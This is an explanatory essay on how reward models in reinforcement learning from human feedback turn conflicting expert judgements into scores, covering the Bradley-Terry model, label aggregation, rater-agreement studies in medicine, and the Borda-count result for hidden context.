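# Learning from experts who disagree: why reward learning becomes brittle and how uncertainty about feedback can be modelled

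## How does a machine learn a goal from human judgements, and what does it assume when they conflict?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. People compare or rate the system's outputs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements as a numerical score. Further training then pushes the system towards outputs that score highly. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision, describes it as now "just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a model trained on web text into a usable assistant. Newer methods reward answers that a computer can check, such as the result of a calculation. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists. A program can test whether code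 runs, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it cannot easily verify that a story is engaging.

Some of the judges are specialists. For HelpSteer3, an open collection of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. Specialists can catch errors that a layperson would miss, but they also have professional convictions about what a good answer looks like, and two competent people may hold different ones. The standard pipeline handles such disagreement with a method developed when the judges were watching clips of simulated robots.

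### From judgements to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. Human judges watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no reward formula.

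*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the same idea to general-purpose language models in three steps to produce InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from every pair. Third, the policy (the system in training, seen as a rule that chooses an output in each situation) generated answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI used the scores to train the policy to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty for moving too far from the model trained in the first step kept the policy's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward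 model's scores were meaningful.

In this last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors, so the way it has learned to handle their conflicting judgements directly affects the policy.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a judge prefers A is then

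P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the score gap. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of preferring A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance of one beating the other.

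To fit the scores, training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the reward model gave a low probability to what the judge in fact chose:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With a gap of 1 in favour of A, a judge who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a judge who picks B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores until the total loss over all the labels stops falling. If a share p of judges picks A, and the network can fit this pair independently of the others, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance that a judge picks A equals p, which happens at a gap of log(p/(1−p)). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the reward model as predicting the log odds that a judge will call one summary better.

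In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write that the usual approach assumes one human, whose desires fit one reward function, and feedback that depends on that human, the example and random noise. They add that reality departs from this in several ways. Christiano and colleagues made the noise more explicit by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people occasionally slip even when the right choice is obvious. Under that adjustment, the predicted probability that the judge prefers either option can never exceed 95%. Neither version allows for a second judge with a different reward function. In practice, developers nonetheless pool many people's labels and fit a single reward model to them, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes.

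### Several labels on one pair

Much of the time nobody sees a conflict, because only one person labels each comparison. To save money, OpenAI collected one label each for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair too. If two contractors with different standards each label half of a batch of similar questions, their disagreement appears in the reward model's training data as an unexplained inconsistency between questions.

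When several labels exist, developers take a majority vote, average the labels, or keep each label as a separate training example. Suppose five experts judge one pair, and three prefer A while two prefer B.

Majority voting, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice, records a win for A and drops the two dissenting votes. This affects the scores more than it may seem to, because when the only label is a win for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Only the other data and deliberate restraints on training then limit the gap. The argument for voting is that it cancels out individual mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labellers matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeller. This gain is modest, because if each labeller had independently had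 a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every pair, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time. Differences in difficulty between pairs could explain the shortfall, as could a standard that the labellers shared but the researchers did not.

Averaging takes into account how strongly each expert feels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). If three experts call the first response, A, slightly better (−1 each) and two call the second, B, much better (+3 each), the plain average is +0.6, and B wins against the majority. The NVIDIA team instead kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged and rounded those, and discarded any pair on which the three lay more than two points apart. In the example the closest three are the −1s, so the pair would enter the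 dataset as a unanimous, slight win for A, with no record that two experts strongly disagreed. The team also left out pairs whose average rounded to zero, because they took a near-zero average as a sign of low confidence. Their measure of agreement, a weighted kappa on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 on the raw labels to 0.878 after these steps. Some of that rise is an automatic result of deleting labels that disagreed.

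Ratings lend themselves to averaging even more directly. For the original *HelpSteer2* dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to score helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained the reward model to minimise squared error, which is smallest when the model predicts the mean score. If half the experts gave an answer 4 and half gave it 0, the best-fitting score would be 2, which none of them gave. Their filters would have removed a split this wide. The vendor and the research team together discarded about half of all annotations, although the researchers acknowledged that differences "can also stem from inherent subjectivity or individual preferences".

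The remaining option is to use every label as its own training example, with three wins for A and two for B. The loss is then lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(3/2), about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring A. A soft label, which records the share of votes instead of a winner, gives the same gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds its labels this way and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends soft labels where disagreement can be legitimate, because they keep the split in the data. The split is kept only as a proportion, however, and Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every label still scored contested pairs much like pairs the annotators agreed on.

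### Two doctors, two answers

A woman whose back has hurt for two weeks asks an AI system whether she needs a scan. Answer A is to wait a month, with a list of warning signs that mean she should come in sooner. Answer B is to have the scan now. Dr Patel ranks A first and Dr Moore ranks B first.

Perhaps Dr Moore was on his fortieth comparison of the afternoon, missed the list of warning signs, and would have chosen A on a fresh reading. If so, his label is noise, a random error around the judgement he would otherwise give, and such errors average out with more labels.

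Or perhaps both doctors read carefully. Dr Patel has seen patients have needless operations after scans showed harmless abnormalities, and Dr Moore once found a tumour too late. Each would repeat their own ranking next week. This is true disagreement, a stable difference between competent judges who start from different standards, values or assumptions. Asking a thousand more doctors would measure the split very precisely but would not resolve it.

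Estimation uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the reward that comes from having too little data. Two labels cannot show whether the profession divides evenly over this patient or nine to one. If the true share favouring A is 60%, an estimate from ten labels will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and one from a thousand by about 1.5. Christiano and colleagues estimated this uncertainty roughly by training several reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and sent people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called the method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse. Even a perfect version would measure only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Given thousands of labels with a steady 60/40 split, all the reward models would arrive at the same gap of 0.41 and show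 no uncertainty, although the doctors would be as divided as before.

### One split, two causes

The same 60/40 split can arise in two different groups of doctors. In the first, every doctor would choose A on a careful reading, but they are careless and pick the wrong answer 40% of the time. In the second, all the doctors are careful, but six in ten care most about avoiding needless treatment and always choose A, while four in ten care most about not missing a tumour and always choose B. The Bradley-Terry model fits both groups with a gap of 0.41, which represents A as slightly better than B.

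That describes neither profession well. In the careless one, A is better by every doctor's standard, and the gap is narrow only because the judges were tired. In the careful one, each doctor may firmly prefer one answer, and the gap shows only that more of them prefer A. A policy that always gives answer A overrides no judgement that the careless doctors would defend on reflection, but it overrules four in ten of the careful doctors every time.

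Asking the same doctor the same question again would separate the two cases. A careless doctor would repeat the first choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a careful one would always repeat it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating questions to check whether a label reflects a settled view. In their account, pooling recovers a true signal when judges share an understanding of what they are assessing, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They also note that a stable difference between judges may come from the wording of the task and not from the judges' values. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass a consistency test.

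AI developers have more commonly reported how often different people agree. That figure doesn't distinguish the two professions, because two different doctors would match 52% of the time in both. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task. Coin-flipping would give 50%. If every pair of responses were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would correspond to labellers splitting about 84 to 16 on each pair. For the summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues put agreement among the researchers at 73%, rising to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed oversights or led one colleague to defer to another. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement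 between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, and calls it poor.

These numbers are old, but experts also disagree in newer data. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two screened experts judged every pair on a five-point scale, and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. This figure is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's, because five options leave more room to differ than two. Still, it is hard to reconcile with one of the key assumptions MultiPref's makers listed, that "there is no variability in intra-group annotators".

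## Do experts truly disagree, or do they make mistakes?

The two experts judging a MultiPref pair gave different labels about half the time. One of them may have misread an answer, or they may have wanted different things from it, and the labels alone don't show which. To find out more, researchers have interviewed experts about their scores, searched contested answers for features that might divide people, and occasionally shown the same person the same item twice. The interviews point to principled disagreement, but the repeated items suggest that many judgements are less settled than they seem in the interviews.

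### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied mental health, where a bad answer can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which answer. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing where they differed. After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

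The researchers used two measures of agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

Here V stands for variance. V(raters) captures how much the raters differ in overall strictness, and V(rest) captures everything else, including slips and one rater's particular reaction to one answer. An ICC of 1 means that the raters gave identical scores, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's alpha starts from the disagreements instead:

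alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if all the scores were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance. Researchers usually consider data with an alpha below 0.67 too unreliable to support conclusions.

| Factor | ICC (single rater) | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
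|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
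| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, averaging the scores of 32 similar psychiatrists would raise the ICC above 0.75, which counts as excellent, even for the boundaries factor. That average would be very stable, but any two of the psychiatrists would still disagree as much as before.

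The boundaries factor concerns whether the AI makes its limits clear and tells users when they need a professional. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, while rater A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. In the interview, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. C considered this reminder essential because the AI cannot know how isolated users are or whom they can turn to. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

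Jafari and colleagues trace these scores to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asking "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed answers that avoided active harm. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made the user close the chat. C emphasised cultural context, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another. If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which in the scoring guide means a partial disclaimer with somewhat over-directive advice, though neither psychiatrist described the answer that way.

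C was evidently applying a fixed standard, because fatigue or misreading would not produce the same score 332 times. But the scoring guide may have widened the gap between A's and C's scores. Its level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. An answer that has no disclaimer but stays within the AI's role fits neither level. C may have scored such answers by the first half of level 2 and A by the second. Better wording could bring their scores closer together, but they would still disagree about whether an AI has to say what it is.

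The interviews also have weaknesses. They took place after the scoring, and the researchers analysed them specifically to explain the statistical patterns. Each of the three people interviewed had a different outlook, so it is impossible to tell whether an outlook reflects a school of psychiatry or one person's habits. Jafari and colleagues present the study as an existence proof and call for replication with other panels.

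### A strict rater and a lenient one may want the same thing

Experts whose scores show low agreement can still agree about which answer is better. Suppose one doctor scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. The variance between answers is 1, the variance between raters is 2 and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 1/3, which is poor. Yet the doctors would agree on every comparison between two answers. The ICC that Jafari and colleagues report counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. Another version excludes such gaps and would be 1 in this example.

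The same gap between raters' average scores can make alpha negative. If one doctor always gives 4 and the other always gives 2, they differ on every answer, whereas random pairs drawn from all their scores would differ only about half the time. Alpha is then about −1, even though neither doctor scores higher when the other scores lower. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 on boundaries to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. The raters' averages of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 could produce a negative alpha without that pattern. The ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, which indicates that the raters' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together.

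A rater whose scores hardly vary also lowers the ICC, because those scores barely distinguish one answer from another. The researchers point out that when A gave an answer a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave 92% of all answers a 2, so the figure would have been about 92% even if C's scores were unrelated to A's.

If a developer sets the pass mark for boundaries at 3, A passes every answer and C fails at least 332 of them. Most of this gap disappears for a reward model trained on comparisons, because C expresses no preference between two answers that both score 2. A and C would conflict again if an answer with an explicit disclaimer were compared with a warmer one without it, but few of the 360 answers contained one.

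Constant gaps between the psychiatrists' scores explain only part of the disagreement in the table. On active listening, their three averages lie within 0.4 points of one another, yet the ICC is only 0.295. Most of that disagreement must concern individual answers, so it would carry over into comparisons. C's standard on boundaries is clearly stable but would mostly disappear from them. Because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, the study reveals little about whether the disagreements that would remain are clinical convictions or passing impressions.

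Two of the paper's other claims need correcting. The first is that C was strict. The scoring guide on the psychiatrists' screens defined 5 on both harm scales as no harm, but in discussing the results, Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as meaning more harm. They therefore conclude that C found the answers both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. On the guide's definition, C found them less dangerous than the others did. This reading is more plausible, since the other would mean that all three psychiatrists judged the typical answer severely harmful. C apparently saw the answers as safe but inadequate, and so was not uniformly strict.

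The data support only a weaker version of the other claim, that answers about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category. Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations had the highest average distance from the mean score, at 0.602, followed by suicidal thoughts at 0.598 and self-harm at 0.566. ADHD had the lowest, at 0.461. The significance test compares suicide with ADHD, which are near opposite ends of the ranking, and picking extremes after seeing the data makes a difference look more certain than it is. Still, seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

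### 186 physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers. In each case, physicians decided whether an answer met one specific criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians agreed more often than they would have by chance, but by less than one might expect from doctors applying a written criterion.

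Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Most of the physicians were about equally strict, perhaps because a yes-or-no question about a specific requirement leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for empathy. Removing the votes of the seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

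Individual outlooks may still matter, because the 2.4% measures only whether some physicians say yes more often than others overall. Suppose Dr Patel favours waiting before a back scan and Dr Moore favours scanning at once. If half the answers recommend waiting and half recommend a scan, each doctor approves half of them, so their identity explains none of the variation even though they disagree about every answer. Differences of this kind would be included in the 81.8%, together with plain inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two, because no physician judged the same case twice. Also, 94% of cases had only two judges, so most disagreements were one against one.

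Some of the disagreement may come from unclear or incomplete questions. In a separate process, physicians had agreed on which questions lacked important information or were ambiguous. The physicians judging the answers disagreed in 28.0% of cases with such a question, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. This fits a remark by psychiatrist B, who had to imagine who was receiving each answer and suspected that the other raters imagined someone else. Two doctors who picture different patients may disagree even if neither has made an error and they share the same values. Telling both of them the patient's age and history might be enough to resolve the disagreement.

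Cases in which medicine has no settled answer produced no extra disagreement, at 13.4%. This is surprising if doctors disagree mainly over hard medical questions. One possible explanation is that doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree on whether an answer admitted the uncertainty, which a HealthBench criterion may assess. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the variation still has no known cause.

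### Looking for reasons

Zhang and colleagues looked for features of the answers that could divide people. They called a pair of answers "diverging" if its annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

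Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair. They sorted ten causes into four classes: an underspecified task, the style of the response, refusals, and errors. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of diverging pairs respectively, and prompts with several reasonable readings to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. Annotators disagreed over how to refuse a request in 20% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and none of HelpSteer2's, so the mix of causes depends heavily on what users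 ask.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes, but their method cannot quite establish that. Two answers to the same question often differ in length, even when all annotators prefer the same one. Without a count of length differences among the uncontested pairs, it is unclear how much length contributed to the disagreements. The researchers also inferred the annotators' reasons from the text without asking them.

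These annotators were also not all experts. MultiPref recruited its 189 annotators through Prolific, with some screening for education, and HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 crowdworkers from the data company Scale AI. A specialist's training offers little guidance on the length and formatting of a response. A dispute among doctors over whether to order a scan is different, and this taxonomy cannot show how common such disputes are.

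If experts disagree because they apply different standards, asking them about those standards should help. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The team tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. One method was model editing, which changes selected internal numbers in a model to insert new information. They first supplied only the expert's professional background, then added the expert's account of how they scored.

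The extra information mostly made the imitation worse. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose by two percentage points for another. In the worst case it dropped from 31.7% to 18.3%. Adding the experts' reasoning on example proposals also left accuracy lower than with background alone for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they cannot fully put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after the original scoring, so the accounts may be partly rationalisations.

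The tools may also be at fault, because researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office, and it may not be able to insert a scoring habit. On innovativeness, the edited model matched the experts' exact scores only 4.1% of the time, worse than random guessing on any scale of up to ten points. The model seems to have kept choosing scores the experts rarely used, which is a likelier explanation than a failure to capture subtle expertise. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the psychiatrists' interviews fully explain their scores, since an expert can describe a coherent philosophy without following it from one answer to the next.

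### Would removing unreliable raters settle it?

The opposing view is that much apparent disagreement comes from people who have no firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, often differently each time. The researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They are not strictly mistakes, because a mistake departs from what someone really thinks and these respondents had no view on the question.

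In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If nearly a fifth of the verdicts depended on careless raters, developers could resolve many disputes by screening raters better.

However, "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A person counts as inconsistent if their ratings vary as much within themes as across them.

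But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 5 to a question about recognising the signs of self-injury and 95 to a request for methods may hold firm views on both, yet the measure will score that person as less consistent. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-injury will look consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who attend to the details and keep people who react to the topic. It also shifts the balance towards stricter raters, since the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

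A simulation in the paper's appendix adds to the doubt. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. They do not report how many verdicts would change with a random half. Some would, because the majority of five raters can easily fall on either side of 50 when a prompt is borderline. So the 18.6% shows that verdicts depend on which raters are drawn, but not that 18.6% of the labels were mistakes. Verdicts would also depend on the draw if the raters belonged to two stable schools of thought. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

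Other results in the same paper are better evidence of instability. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 such cases of identical content with clearly different scores. Because they had searched for inconsistent cases, these show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. The raters were also members of the public judging greetings and provocations, and a psychiatrist reading an answer to a suicidal patient presumably has a firmer opinion.

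### Asking the same expert twice

Asking the same expert the same question twice is a more direct way to tell disagreement from error. If a 2:1 split were pure noise, experts would often contradict themselves, like the careless doctors described earlier, and would give the same answer both times only 56% of the time (0.667² + 0.333²). If the split came from two stable schools of thought, each expert would always repeat their answer.

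Real groups will lie somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that a particular expert picks A, and let p be the average of q over all the experts. Then

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

agreement of one expert with themselves = p² + (1 − p)² + 2 × variance of q

Experts who differ in a stable way agree with themselves more often than with one another, and the gap between the two rates measures how much they differ. The gap is twice the variance of q, the probability that an expert picks the first of two options. If all experts have the same q, the variance and the gap are both zero. If two-thirds of the experts have a q of 1 and the rest a q of 0, the variance is 2/9 and the gap is 44 percentage points. If members of these two groups slip one time in ten, they agree with themselves 82% of the time and with one another 54% of the time. A developer could then attribute 28 of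 the 46 points of disagreement between experts to stable differences and 18 to slips.

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. *Pathology review in cancer research* explains that a single round of assessments cannot separate a pathologist's own inconsistency from real differences between pathologists. For repeated rounds, it recommends hiding anything that would identify a slide, changing the order and leaving time between rounds, because pathologists may otherwise remember their first answers and repeat them. But if the interval is too long, they may sincerely change their minds.

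AI researchers have seldom run the test, and none of the studies described here ran it on a large group of experts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten ordinary participants compare the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first found one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). Some of the other 12 were switches to "about the same" rather than reversals. The sample is small, but it suggests that slight preferences are poor evidence of a lasting difference between people. The pairs on which Zhang and colleagues found strong opposing preferences are therefore a better place to look for true disagreement than the full 39%.

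Lin and colleagues had their experts score the same cases twice, about three months apart. In the second round, the experts left 37.5% of the scores unchanged, raised 37.5% by one point and lowered 25% by one point. Lin and colleagues do not report the number of cases, but there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth. A one-point shift may not matter for an isolated score, but it can easily reverse a comparison between two similar proposals.

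Medicine has firmer numbers on how often experts repeat their own judgements, and they vary widely with the task. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, newly trained pathologists judged whether the level of a protein in each of 15 tumour samples exceeded a cutoff, then judged the same samples again the next day. Across 4,441 repeated assessments, they agreed with their first verdict 95.9% of the time at one cutoff and 91.4% at another. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. If physicians are that inconsistent when they judge chatbot answers, a large part of HealthBench's unexplained variation would come from physicians disagreeing with themselves.

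Stable differences between experts sometimes show up even without repeat ratings. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, each pathologist reviewed the same 792 slides, but the share they diagnosed as non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%. Random slips would largely even out over so many slides, so the pathologists must have used different thresholds for the diagnosis. The pattern resembles psychiatrist C's 332 identical scores.

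However, correcting for each person's leniency does not always help. *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?* describes 15 pathologists who estimated how many cells in a tumour were dividing. Four months later, they disagreed about the same tumours as widely as before. A personal correction for each pathologist, calculated from other tumours, did not reduce the disagreement, so a general tendency to score high or low did not explain it.

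Developers of AI systems could run the same check at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, preferably in a different session. They calculate that 500 repeats at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Experts charge far more per label, but the repeats would still add about 5% to the cost.

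## What does a standard reward model learn from conflicting judgements?

Developers who skip this check fit one set of scores to both judges' mistakes and their sincere disagreements. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as who the judge was, which standard they applied, or how tired they felt. They proved that when there is hidden context, the scores from Bradley-Terry training rank outputs in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

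### Scores follow the average win rate

An output's Borda count is the chance that a random judge prefers it to a random alternative:

BC(A) = average over all outputs X of P(A over X)

A comparison of A with itself counts as one half. To see why training reproduces this order, consider the point at which no small change to any score lowers the loss any further. Nudging r(A) upwards changes the loss in proportion to the difference between A's average win rate as the reward model predicts it and A's average win rate in the labels. At the minimum, the two must therefore be equal for every output:

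average over X of σ(r(A) − r(X)) = average over X of P(A over X)

The logistic function σ is increasing, so the left-hand side rises with r(A). Every output is also compared with the same alternatives, so an output preferred more often in the labels must have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the ordering result also holds when the model is false, which is the relevant case for experts with different standards. The result assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair of outputs, and a reward model that can give each output any score, regardless of the others' scores.

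The Borda count can also be read as an average of ranks. An output's score is the share of the other outputs that each judge ranks below it, averaged over the judges. The score depends on how many alternatives the output beats, but not on how much better it is than each of them. Expected utility instead averages how much each judge values the output.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Every judge valued each option below 0.8 at its number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half of the judges and nothing to the other half, so their average value was still their number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks options 0.9 and 0.4 equally, although the former is worth more than twice as much on average.

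### When the standard method gets the order right

The best defence of the standard method comes from the same paper. Suppose each judgement reflects an output's average value plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, as with the careless doctors described earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned order then matches the order of expected utility, under a mild condition that ordinary bell-shaped and uniform errors satisfy. The better of two outputs is more likely to beat any given alternative, so it has the higher average win rate. Halpern and colleagues note that the method has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

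The errors have to be alike across answers as well as independent. If experts often misjudge long technical answers but seldom misjudge short ones, the reward model can rank an excellent long answer below a good short one. True disagreement breaks this condition more thoroughly. For example, Dr Moore's preference for early scans raises his opinion of every answer that recommends a scan and lowers his opinion of every answer that advises waiting.

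A better algorithm would not solve this, because comparisons leave out information it would need. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations, which could be two professions. Everyone in both values answer A at 0. In one profession, half the members value answer B at +3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In the other, half value B at +1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Half the members of each profession prefer B, so an algorithm that receives only comparisons gets the same data from both. It must therefore give both the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them. Halpern and colleagues add that random variation in people's choices does not generally remove the ambiguity. It would do so only if the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with its advantage, and in the Bradley-Terry model it follows a curve.

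### A grant that most students do not need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose AI assistant guides high-school students through college admissions. The company asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Most users come from wealthier families and prefer other answers.

The original example has no amounts, so suppose that 80% of students lose 1 unit of value when the answer mentions the grant, because it wastes a little of their time, and 20% gain 20 units, because they learn how to pay for college. The average effect of mentioning it is

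0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

If every student picks the answer that suits them, only 20% of the labels favour mentioning the grant, and the learned score gap is

ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

The reward model therefore favours leaving the grant out. The gap would still be −1.39 if the poorer students gained 2 units or 2,000.

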